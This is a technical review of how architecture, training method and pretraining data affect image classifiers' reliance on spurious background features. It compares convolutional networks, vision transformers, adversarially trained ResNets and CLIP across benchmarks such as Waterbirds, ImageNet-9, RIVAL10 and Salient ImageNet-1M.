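# How architecture and training affect image classifiers' reliance on spurious features

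## Spurious features and the models that are compared

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "hummingbird" or "fireboat". Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from large collections of labelled or captioned photographs. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels, and nothing in that procedure separates an object from its surroundings. Ships float on water and hummingbirds come to feeders, so water and feeders also help predict the label. A network that relies on these spurious features can do well on ordinary photographs but fail on a ship in dry dock. Researchers have measured this reliance in convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image, and CLIP, a model that learns from captions. They still disagree about how much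 of any difference comes from the architecture, the training or the test.

### Core and spurious features

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) define the core features of a class as those that are always part of the object, and its spurious features as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it. For example, a beak is a core feature of a bird, while the water behind a ship is a spurious feature of the ship. The same pattern can be core for some classes and spurious for others. The network they examined used a mountain-like pattern for marmots and skis, where it is spurious, and also for valleys and volcanoes, where it is core.

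A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a spurious feature and a label in a dataset. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as examples, and notes that these correlations tend to change when the data come from a new source. Texture fits Singla and colleagues' definition poorly, because a bird's plumage, for example, is part of the bird.

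Papers use "spurious" in different senses. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) sorts 287 papers by how they use the word. In 44% of them a spurious correlation is one that fails to generalise to new data, in 36% one that is irrelevant to the task, in 28% one that does harm, and in 18% one that a human would not use (a paper could be counted in more than one group). Defining spurious features as those that are not part of the object is closest to the irrelevance sense, and it can conflict with the others. For example, water is spurious under this definition because it is not part of a ship, but it generalises quite well because most photographs of ships will continue to show water.

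Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered test set. This set usually comes from the same source as the training images and contains the same correlations, so clean accuracy doesn't distinguish correct answers based on spurious features from those based on other features.

### Using a cue and being harmed by it

Relying on a spurious feature is sometimes sensible. When the glare of a burning match hides the stick, or the stick is mostly outside the frame, the flame is good evidence that a matchstick is there. Singla and colleagues show an image of this kind that their network classified correctly because of the flame. The same network misclassified a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy-looking sky.

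They also checked how often spurious features hurt and how often they help. For each class, they compared how strongly its core and spurious features responded in images the network wrongly assigned to the class and in images it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious responses and weaker core responses, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. In 17 classes, the pattern was reversed and the spurious features helped. The remaining classes, over 200 of the 324 examined, showed neither pattern, and the analysis covers only one network. Still, it shows that removing every spurious feature would make the network get some images wrong that it now gets right. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) makes a related point about people, who also use context and may need the background when an object is blurred or distorted.

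Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) concede in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that spurious features are difficult to define properly, and they focus on the harmful ones. Let C_k be the set of all images that contain an object of class k, and let S be the set of all images that contain some feature, such as a bird feeder. The feature is correlated with the class if it occurs frequently with the object but also occurs without it, so that both C_k ∩ S and S \ C_k have members. They call the feature spurious only once a classifier has learned to treat it as a sign of the class, and harmful if it can by itself make the classifier predict the class when no object of that class is in the image.

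Classifying an empty feeder as a hummingbird is harmful in this sense. About 15% of the hummingbird images in the training set studied show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The error may not lower clean accuracy, because test photographs from the same source will contain few feeders without hummingbirds. Harm can also arise when two classes share a cue. Water jets occur with both fireboats and fountains, and a classifier trained on more images of them with one may give that label to the other.

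### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Photographs collected from the web contain spurious correlations of unknown strength. To control that strength, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut each bird out of the photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, using that dataset's pixel-level outlines, and pasted it onto a scene from a second dataset, Places. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest.

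In the training set 95% of the waterbirds stand against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. That leaves very few exceptions among the 4,795 training images, as the counts that Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give for each combination make plain:

| Bird | Background | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 |
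| Landbird | Water | 184 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 |

Each combination of a class with a value of the spurious attribute forms a group, so Waterbirds has four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all of them:

worst-group accuracy = min_g Acc_g,

where Acc_g is the accuracy on group g. Suppose a classifier ignored the bird altogether and went by the background. On images in the training proportions it would be right 4,555 times out of 4,795, which is 95%, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Real networks are less extreme. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

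Average accuracies on Waterbirds are comparable only between papers that compute them the same way. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, because a 5% share would leave too few birds on the unusual background to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues weight the accuracies on the four groups by the groups' sizes in the training set, which gives the background-only classifier its 95%. Roder and Schweighofer report unweighted accuracy on the test images, where the same classifier would get 50%. The weighting does not affect worst-group accuracy. The validation set, which researchers use to choose training settings, is balanced in the same way as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that in practice it would often be as skewed as the training data, which would make it harder to choose settings.

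### ImageNet-9

Waterbirds has only two classes, and a network must be trained on them before it can be tested. ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues built, also swaps backgrounds but can test existing classifiers of everyday objects. They grouped classes from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad categories (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) with 450 test images each. They cut out the objects with a segmentation algorithm and removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand.

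The background gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between two versions of the test set, Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. In Mixed-Same, each object sits on a background from a random image of its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class and gives no information about the label. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, for instance, scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues use Mixed-Same as the baseline rather than the original photographs because both mixed sets contain rough edges and traces of the old background, and the effects of these artefacts largely cancel in the subtraction.

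They also made versions with the object removed. Networks trained only on these backgrounds classified around 40 to 50% of the images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing, so the backgrounds contain a good deal of information. Some of it comes from the object, though. The blanked-out box still shows the object's size, and a network trained only on objects against a black background reached about 23% on background-only images.

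Researchers still use the cut-and-paste method. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) describes control images that show a cut-out object on plain black, plain white or random noise. Other studies keep the whole photograph and add noise to the object or its surroundings. They summarize the results in a score, relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) or relative core sensitivity (RCS), that adjusts for the model's general robustness to noise.

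### How each model turns an image into a label

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter gives a high value wherever its pattern occurs, an edge for example, and later layers apply further filters to the resulting maps, so that they respond to larger and more complex patterns. The design builds in two assumptions: that neighbouring pixels belong together (locality), and that a pattern which moves across the image should produce the same response in the new place (translation equivariance). A typical network ends by averaging each of its last maps over the whole image, which leaves a list of numbers φ(x), the feature vector of image x. The score of class k is then a weighted sum,

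f_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k,

where the weights w_kj and the constant b_k come from training. The class with the highest score becomes the label. A feature with a positive weight raises the score whether it responds to a beak or to water. ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcut connections that carry the input of a group of layers past them, and BiT (Big Transfer) models are ResNets of a later design.

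A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into square patches. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) gives the example of a 384 × 384 pixel image, which yields 576 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds information about its position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. A stack of blocks then repeatedly updates all the vectors. In each block's self-attention step, every vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the others, with weights computed from the vectors' contents. A patch of sky in one corner can therefore affect a patch of feathers in the opposite corner as early as the first block, while a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. The final class token vector is φ(x), and a linear layer produces the scores as before.

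An adversarially trained ResNet has the same architecture as an ordinary one but is trained on altered images. An algorithm changes each image, within a small limit, to raise the network's loss (the measure of its error) as much as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. Researchers call the result a robust ResNet, where "robust" refers only to such small alterations. Singla and colleagues tested versions trained with two limits on the size of the alteration.

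Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn a picture and a piece of text into vectors of the same length. They trained both encoders on 400 million images from the internet and the texts that accompanied them. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and adjusts the encoders to raise the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

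To classify an image with CLIP, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a dog." CLIP computes a vector for each prompt and one for the image, then picks the class whose prompt vector is most similar to the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. The text encoder in effect supplies the weights w_kj that other networks learn from labels, so changing a prompt's wording changes the classifier. Radford and colleagues found that this kind of prompt raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the class name alone, and that combining 80 prompts added another 3.5. The image encoder can be a ResNet or a vision transformer, and "CLIP" refers to the training method that both versions share.

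### Pretraining, linear probing and fine-tuning

The two usual training collections are ImageNet-1k, with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, and ImageNet-21k, with about 21,000 classes and roughly ten times as many images (12.8 million, according to Ghosal and colleagues). "ImageNet" alone normally means ImageNet-1k. Pretraining means training a model on a large general collection before adapting it to a particular task.

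A network pretrained on ImageNet has no output for "waterbird", so researchers add a new linear layer and train it on the Waterbirds training set. They can train only that layer on the frozen network's features, which is called a linear probe, or train the whole network, which is called fine-tuning and also changes the features. The background predicts the label in 95% of the 4,795 training images, so either model's reliance on the background may come from pretraining or from these images. Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on Waterbirds, so the training set cannot be the cause when it mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird.

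### Why the models are hard to compare

A clean experiment would change the architecture and keep everything else. Researchers mostly work with published models, however, and these differ in several ways at once:

| Model | Architecture | Training signal | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | Convolutional | Class labels | ImageNet-1k |
| BiT-M | Convolutional | Class labels | ImageNet-21k |
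| DeiT | Transformer | Class labels | ImageNet-1k |
| ViT, as Ghosal and colleagues use it | Transformer | Class labels | ImageNet-21k |
| Robust ResNet | Convolutional | Class labels, on adversarially altered images | ImageNet-1k |
| CLIP | Either | Matching images with captions | 400 million web images |

DeiT and ViT share an architecture but differ in both pretraining data and augmentation (the random cropping, recolouring or blending of images during training), so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the pretraining data. Singla and colleagues suspect that the difference in augmentation matters. They wonder whether heavy augmentation makes a network rely more on the object's surroundings, since many modern augmentations can damage the part of the image that shows the object. They had not tested this idea.

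BiT-M and ViT share their pretraining data but come in different sizes. The BiT-M models that Ghosal and colleagues use have between 23.5 and 211 million parameters, and the ViTs have between 5.6 and 86.1 million. CLIP differs from both in nearly every respect, including how the label is produced. Radford and colleagues caution that many things also differ in their own comparison of CLIP with an earlier zero-shot system, which used a tenth of CLIP's data and probably less than a thousandth of its training compute. For a closer comparison, they trained a CLIP ResNet-50 on the earlier system's dataset. Few comparisons of spurious features can include such a control.

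The models also differ in clean accuracy. Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on every version of ImageNet-9, including those showing only backgrounds. Some studies therefore report effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds what its clean accuracy predicts.

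## Comparisons of all the model families on the same images

One way to compare very different models is to add noise to part of a photograph. If noise over the water lowers a network's accuracy on ships, the network probably uses the water. Researchers at the University of Maryland made two large comparisons this way in 2022, one on ten broad classes and one on nearly all of ImageNet. In both, robust ResNets and CLIP models relied more on the surroundings than ordinary ResNets did, but the results for transformers seem to differ between the two. A later comparison of 326 models, which swapped backgrounds instead of adding noise, found much smaller differences.

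### How the noise test works

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used photographs in which people had outlined the object by hand. Their test has four steps:

1. Turn the outline into a mask m, which is 1 for every pixel on the object and 0 everywhere else.
2. Draw a random number for every value in the image x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. These numbers form the noise n, and a larger σ means stronger noise.
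3. Make two damaged copies of the image, one with noise only on the object and one with noise only on the background.
4. Classify both copies of every test image and compare the two accuracies.

In symbols, the damaged copies are

x_fg = clip(x + n ⊙ m) and x_bg = clip(x + n ⊙ (1 − m)),

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and clip resets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground) and a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background. A model that goes mainly by the object should lose more when the noise covers the object, so a_bg should be higher than a_fg.

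The plain difference between the two is hard to compare across models, because some models tolerate noise much better than others wherever it falls. A very tolerant model gets nearly everything right in both cases and a very fragile one gets nearly everything wrong, so both show a small difference whatever they rely on. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the largest one possible for a model with the same average accuracy under noise. With ā = (a_fg + a_bg)/2, relative foreground sensitivity is

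RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a given ā, since accuracy can't go below 0 or above 1. If ā is above one half, the gap is widest when a_bg is 1. Then a_fg is 2ā − 1, and the gap is 2(1 − ā). If ā is below one half, the gap is widest when a_fg is 0, and it equals 2ā. RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

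Suppose one model scores 90% with noise on the background and 80% with noise on the object, while another scores 55% and 45%. Both have a gap of 10 points. The more accurate model averages 85%, so its gap could be at most 30 points (100% against 70%), and its RFS is 10/30, or 0.33. The less accurate model averages 50%, so its gap could be as large as 100 points, and its RFS is 10/100, or 0.10.

Singla and colleagues use the same formula with core accuracy and spurious accuracy:

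RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where ā is now the mean of those two accuracies. The names are easy to mix up. Core accuracy is the accuracy that remains when noise covers everything except the core features, so a high value means the model can manage without the surroundings.

### RIVAL10

Moayeri and colleagues used their own dataset, RIVAL10 ("rich visual attributes with localization"). It contains about 26,000 ImageNet images, about 5,300 of them for testing, in ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Each class combines two ImageNet classes; the ship class, for example, contains ocean liners and container vessels. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, outlined the objects and marked 18 attributes, such as beaks, wheels and floppy ears. To qualify, workers had to draw outlines whose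 average intersection over union with reference outlines was at least 0.7. Intersection over union is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

Moayeri and colleagues compared 17 models: ResNets, robust ResNets, ViTs, DeiTs, CLIP models with either kind of image encoder, and SimCLR. SimCLR, used here with a ResNet-50, learns without labels by matching two altered versions of the same image. Its training, like CLIP's, is contrastive, meaning that it learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The researchers gave each model a linear probe for the ten classes. On undamaged test images, the models scored between 91.8% (a robust ResNet-18) and 99.7% (the largest DeiT). RIVAL10's test images overlap with ImageNet-1k, which most of the models had trained on, so these scores are a poor measure of accuracy on new photographs.

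The noise had seven equally spaced strengths, from σ = 30/255 to σ = 210/255. At the highest strength, more than half of the values in a mid-grey patch become 0 or 1, and little of the original remains visible. For each image and strength, they drew the noise ten times for the object and ten times for the background.

Robust ResNets had the lowest RFS, far below ordinary ResNets. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability to adversarial changes, and robust ResNets are less vulnerable. The size of the adversarial changes used in training hardly affected RFS. SimCLR had the next lowest RFS, and contrastively trained models generally had lower RFS among both ResNets and transformers.

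At low noise levels, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets. As the noise grew, RFS rose in transformers but stayed mostly flat in ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift their attention between regions depending on how damaged each region is. This is plausible because self-attention computes new weights for every image, but they inferred it from the accuracy curves rather than from the attention weights.

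Among the transformers, DeiTs had a much lower RFS than ViTs. Moayeri and colleagues tentatively attributed this to DeiT's heavy augmentation, although the two families also differ in pretraining data. ViTs that split the image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels had a lower average RFS than those using 16 × 16 patches. Model size doesn't seem to explain the main results. Every type except the CLIP transformers included a model with about 23 million parameters, and the same trends appeared when only these models were compared.

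The object's class also had a large effect. To score single images, Moayeri and colleagues replaced the two accuracies in the RFS formula with the model's probability for the correct class. Across models of similar size, ships and birds scored low, and noise on the background often hurt performance more than noise on the object. Classes differed less in DeiTs and ViTs, and ViTs had high foreground sensitivity in every class. An average over ten classes therefore depends a good deal on the choice of classes.

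Moayeri and colleagues also checked the results with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to produce a heatmap of the regions that most influence a prediction. The overlap between heatmap and object was similar for most models, and robust ResNets were among those with high overlap, despite their reliance on the background. A heatmap centred on the object therefore doesn't show that the model can do without the background. The heatmaps did help to find spurious features. Sorting the images by how poorly the heatmap matched the object revealed water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds.

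Another test replaced the whole background with plain grey. Robust ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, while transformers still performed well. When the researchers trained new linear layers on the grey-background images, only the transformers' features gave high accuracy. So transformers use the background, but their features still describe the object well without it. Greying out a single part of the object, such as a beak or a wheel, had little effect on any model. The largest average drop was about 3.5 points, in CLIP ResNets, and most combinations of model and part dropped by less than one point.

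### Salient ImageNet-1M

Outlining objects by hand is slow, and RIVAL10 covers only 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Singla and colleagues covered nearly all 1,000 in Salient ImageNet-1M by taking the masks from a neural network and asking people to label what the network had detected. The dataset extends an earlier one that covered 232 classes. Mazda Moayeri and Soheil Feizi worked on both this study and the RIVAL10 study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

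The masks come from a robust ResNet-50. For each class k, Singla and colleagues averaged each feature φ_j over the training images that the network assigned to the class. They multiplied this average by the weight w_kj to get the feature's typical contribution to the class score, and kept the five features with the largest contributions. This produced 5,000 class-feature pairs.

Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each class-feature pair. They saw the images in which the feature responded most strongly, heatmaps of where it responded, and copies altered to amplify it. They decided whether the feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 4,370 pairs were core and 630 were spurious. In 357 classes, at least one of the five features was spurious, and in 15 of those classes, all five were.

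To turn a feature into a mask, they used the map of where the feature responds, which the network produces just before it averages over the image. They scaled this map to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged it to the size of the image. Since a feature might respond to different things in different photographs, workers also compared heatmaps across 15 images for each pair. The workers judged that the heatmaps showed the same thing throughout for 96% of the core pairs and 87% of the spurious ones.

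A result from RIVAL10 supports labelling the features separately for each class. Moayeri and colleagues looked for the feature of a robust ResNet-50 that best matched the floppy ears in ten dog images. That feature also matched the ears of other dogs quite well. When they repeated the search without restricting it to one class, the resulting features did not separate images with an attribute from images without it.

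The test set contains 226,946 images, the 65 with the strongest response for each pair. For each image, Singla and colleagues merged the core maps by taking the highest value at every pixel. Because the merged maps often missed the edges of the core region, they widened the maps by up to 30 pixels in each direction, on images 224 pixels across. They then applied noise with σ = 0.25 to either the widened core region or everything else. The comparison of models therefore counts everything outside the core region as spurious, whether or not it tends to occur with the class, and doesn't use the masks of the 630 spurious features.

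The comparison covered 42 published models, which were not retrained on a smaller set of classes. CLIP classified the images zero-shot, using eight caption templates per class. The average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, and zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest RCS of all. Models with almost the same clean accuracy could also differ widely in core accuracy. The gap was 9 points between EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, both convolutional networks.

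The appendix gives the values for each model. The table shows a selection, including two models trained with DINO, another method that learns from images without labels. The "limit" of a robust ResNet is the largest alteration allowed in its training.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| Robust ResNet-50, limit 1 | 91.7% | 84.6% | 56.1% | 0.48 |
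| Robust ResNet-50, limit 3 | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.7% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 0.27 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 80.8% | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 70.0% | 0.34 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 0.28 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 |

The drop in the robust ResNets' average comes entirely from the two models with a limit of 3. With a limit of 1, both the ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than their ordinary versions. Singla and colleagues note that the gap grows with the limit, but in these figures there is no gap at the lower limit. On RIVAL10, by contrast, robust ResNets had a low RFS at both limits.

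The difference between architectures also varies with the training method. It is clear in CLIP, where the two ResNets average 0.25 and the two transformers 0.13. With DINO, the ResNet-50 and the ViT-S/16 score the same. MoCo-v3, a third method that needs no labels, gives 0.28 for a ResNet-50 and 0.34 and 0.29 for two transformers. Training without labels lowered the average for ResNets by 0.15 and raised it for transformers by 0.10, so the gap between the architectures appears mostly in models trained with labels. One exception among those models is ViT-T/16, a very small transformer with 61% clean accuracy, whose RCS of 0.52 is higher than ResNet-50's.

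Singla and colleagues conjecture that the scores may be low because transformers lack convolution's built-in assumptions, or because zero-shot CLIP's text prompts may add another source of spurious cues. They stress that testing both explanations would take further experiments.

### Weak and strong noise

Transformers had a much lower RCS than convolutional networks, but their RFS rose with the noise. The noise level explains at least part of this apparent disagreement between the studies. Singla and colleagues used only σ = 0.25 (about 64/255), which is very close to the second lowest of the seven levels on RIVAL10 (60/255). At low levels, transformers sometimes scored below ResNets on RIVAL10 as well.

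The two sets of results can therefore both be right. Singla and colleagues say the RIVAL10 study also found lower foreground sensitivity in transformers, but it found this only under weak noise, and not for every transformer it tested. Singla and colleagues used a single noise level, so their own data can't show whether transformers would catch up on Salient ImageNet-1M under stronger noise.

It isn't obvious which noise level is the better test. Weak noise leaves the background readable, so it tests how a model reacts to slight damage. Strong noise removes most of the background's content, so it comes closer to testing whether the model can do without the background. Transformers did well on RIVAL10 when the background was plain grey, which fits their high RFS under strong noise. Their low RCS at σ = 0.25 is therefore weak evidence that they would fail if the usual background were missing.

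### What the normalisation does to the rankings

Some of the rankings also depend on dividing by the largest possible gap. ViT-B/32, a transformer with larger patches, has an RCS of only 0.18, against 0.46 for ResNet-50. Yet it lost less accuracy when noise covered everything except the core (5.1 points, against 7.8), which by itself would suggest that it depended less on the surroundings. Its RCS is lower because it fell only 13.0 points from its clean accuracy when noise covered the core, while ResNet-50 fell 34.6.

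The contrast is sharper for individual spurious features. For one such feature of three-toed sloths, Singla and colleagues added noise to 65 images, only where the feature responded. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 32.3%, ViT-B/32's from 87.7% to 83.1%, and CLIP ViT-B/32's from 67.7% to zero. The raw drop in accuracy is more useful for estimating how many predictions will fail when the surroundings change, while RCS is better for judging whether a model favours the object, given how well it tolerates noise in general.

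The formula also assumes that any model could reach 100% accuracy under noise. CLIP ViT-B/16 classifies only 76.6% of the clean images correctly, so it is unlikely to reach 100% on noisy ones. The formula therefore overestimates its largest possible gap, which makes its RCS too low. This affects RCS more than RFS, because every model on RIVAL10 had a clean accuracy above 90%.

The published figures allow a rough check. If A is a model's clean accuracy, replacing 100% with A gives

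(core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 min(ā, A − ā)).

By this measure ResNet-50 scores 0.63 and DeiT-B/16 scores 0.57, a much smaller difference than between their RCS values of 0.46 and 0.22. The robust ResNet-50 with a limit of 3 scores 0.67, slightly above the ordinary ResNet-50, although its RCS is well below the ordinary model's. The robust ResNet-18 still scores lower than the ordinary one, at 0.61 against 0.69. CLIP ViT-B/32 still has the lowest score of the 42 models, at 0.38.

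This alternative is also flawed, because four of the convolutional networks were more accurate with noise around the core than on clean images, which pushes their scores above 1. Still, it suggests that low clean accuracy isn't the only reason CLIP transformers rank low. The evidence on adversarial training from Salient ImageNet-1M looks weaker, since it changes direction for ResNet-50. RIVAL10 gives firmer evidence on adversarial training, because robust ResNets also lost the most accuracy on grey backgrounds, a result that doesn't involve the formula.

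### Noise, masks and prompts

The noise test relies on the premise, which Singla and colleagues state, that noise in a region should have no effect on a model that doesn't use that region. This may not hold in practice, because real photographs don't contain noise that stops at the edge of an object, and a network may react to the strange texture instead of the loss of the cue underneath. Model families could differ in how they react. Adversarial training, for instance, changes a network's response to small pixel changes, and dividing by the largest possible gap corrects only for the overall level of noise tolerance.

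Region size might also bias the result, because the same noise per pixel adds up to more in a large background than on a small object. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by repeating their analysis with the same total noise in each region, at eight noise levels. The trends were nearly identical, although the differences between classes became slightly smaller.

The masks of Salient ImageNet-1M have a different problem. They mark the features that one robust ResNet-50 used, and other models may recognise an object by parts that this network doesn't use. If a transformer uses a bird's tail and the mask covers only the head, noise on the tail will count as noise on the surroundings, and the transformer's core accuracy will fall even though it was using the bird. Widening the masks reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The bias should favour robust ResNets, since the masks come from one of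 them, so it probably doesn't explain why the versions with a limit of 3 scored low. It could well exaggerate the gap between convolutional networks and transformers. RIVAL10's hand-drawn outlines cover the whole object, so they avoid this problem.

Using outlines of ten broad classes limits what the comparison can show. Moayeri and colleagues say they can't predict whether models would abandon shortcuts or use more of them on a harder task. Telling a ship from a frog takes less detail than telling an ocean liner from a container vessel. Singla and colleagues argue that features which matter for the 1,000 original classes may go unused when a new linear layer has to separate only ten, so they consider their own results stronger.

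CLIP scored low under two different procedures. On RIVAL10 it used a linear layer trained on labelled images, and on Salient ImageNet-1M it classified images zero-shot from text prompts. Prompts may contribute to the low scores, but they can't fully explain them, because contrastive training was associated with lower RFS even when a linear layer was used. Neither study tested the same CLIP encoder with both procedures on the same images.

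CLIP's training data also differ from those of the other models. Radford and colleagues built a dataset around 30 times larger than ImageNet-21k, from different sources, so CLIP's low RFS could be due to its data, its training method or both. The appendix of the RIVAL10 study lists the data as YFCC100M, a public collection of 100 million photographs. This appears to be a mistake, because the study used the CLIP weights from Radford and colleagues, who built their own dataset after finding that only about 15 million of the YFCC100M photographs had a title or description in natural English. If CLIP had been trained on those 15 million, its training set would have been about the size of ImageNet-21k, and its low RFS would have pointed towards the training method.

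### A comparison with swapped backgrounds

The broadest recent comparison avoids noise. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured nine properties of 326 published models, including one that they call object focus:

object focus = 1 − (accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand).

The part in brackets is the background gap from ImageNet-9. ResNet-50's object focus of 0.93 therefore means a gap of 7 points, close to the 6 points that Xiao and colleagues measured in 2020.

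For each comparison, Hesse and colleagues chose subsets of models that were as alike as possible. For example, they compared adversarially trained models with their standard counterparts, and vision-language models such as CLIP with the same image encoders trained on labels.

| Comparison | Average object focus | Statistical evidence of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks / transformers | 0.92 / 0.93 | p < 0.05 |
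| Standard / adversarially trained | 0.94 / 0.93 | None (p > 0.2) |
| Standard / vision-language | 0.93 / 0.93 | None (p > 0.2) |
| Supervised / self-supervised, linear probe | 0.93 / 0.88 | p < 0.1 |
| Supervised / self-supervised, fine-tuned | 0.93 / 0.95 | p < 0.05 |

These results don't confirm the rankings from the noise tests. Transformers score slightly higher than convolutional networks, and vision-language models are level with the rest. Adversarially trained models score one point lower on average, which is in the expected direction, but the difference is too small to rely on. Hesse and colleagues discuss only one CLIP model's score individually, that of CLIP ViT-L/14. Its object focus is 0.94, slightly higher than ResNet-50's.

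The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement about architecture. Hesse and colleagues paired networks of similar size and left out convolutional networks designed before 2020, the year vision transformers appeared. Almost all the convolutional networks that Singla and colleagues tested were older designs, such as VGG and ResNet, while most of their transformers were newer. Hesse and colleagues also advise caution about their own comparison, because they could control for fewer differences between architectures than between training methods.

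The tests also measure different things. A noisy background carries less information than the original, while a swapped background is sharp and may point to the wrong class. A model could ignore noise and still be misled by a clear picture of water, or the reverse. ImageNet-9 has only nine broad classes, and object focus is the loss in percentage points, unadjusted for the model's accuracy. Differences that look large after division, as with RCS, can be only a point or two on this measure. The swap is the more direct test for predicting how models handle objects in front of the wrong scenery. Its results don't support the view that CLIP or transformers are unusually dependent on the background, at least for these nine categories.

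Object focus in self-supervised models (those that learn without labels) falls to 0.88 with a linear probe and rises to 0.95 with fine-tuning. Moayeri and colleagues used linear probes for every model on RIVAL10, so SimCLR's RFS, which was one of the lowest, may be partly due to leaving its features unchanged. Hesse and colleagues also point out that the low object focus under linear probing is unexpected, because self-supervised transformers are known for attention maps that closely follow the object's outline. As with the heatmaps on RIVAL10, a map that fit the object well was a poor guide to how much the model used the background.

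## Convolution and self-attention

Transformers had a much lower average RCS than convolutional networks on Salient ImageNet-1M (0.23 against 0.41), but Hesse and colleagues found almost no difference between the two when they swapped image backgrounds. Training also differed between the architectures in both comparisons, so neither isolates the effect of architecture. That effect can't be predicted from the designs alone either, because convolution and self-attention each have some properties that could increase a network's reliance on the background and others that could reduce it.

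### What the two designs predict

In a convolutional network, the final averaging step gives every position equal weight. If r_j(p) is the response of filter j at position p, and the last map has P positions, the feature is

φ_j = (1/P) Σ_p r_j(p).

If a bird fills a fifth of the picture, four fifths of the positions in the average lie on the background. The network also applies the same filters across the image, so a filter that responds to ripples will respond wherever there is water. The network can ignore the water only by learning filters that respond weakly to it, or by giving the filters that do respond to it little weight in the class scores. On this reasoning, convolution should increase reliance on the background.

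Self-attention uses a weighted average instead. In simplified form, the class token takes in

z = Σ_p α_p v_p, with Σ_p α_p = 1,

where v_p is a vector computed from patch p and the weight α_p depends on what the patches contain. If nearly all the weight goes to the bird, the background drops out.

One can argue just as easily that convolution reduces reliance on spurious features. Small filters keep information about a beak separate from information about distant water for several layers, and a beak detector learned from birds on water works unchanged on land. A transformer has to learn such regularities from examples, and it can mix information about water into the bird's vectors from the first block. If water predicts the label, training can also shift attention weight from the bird to the water.

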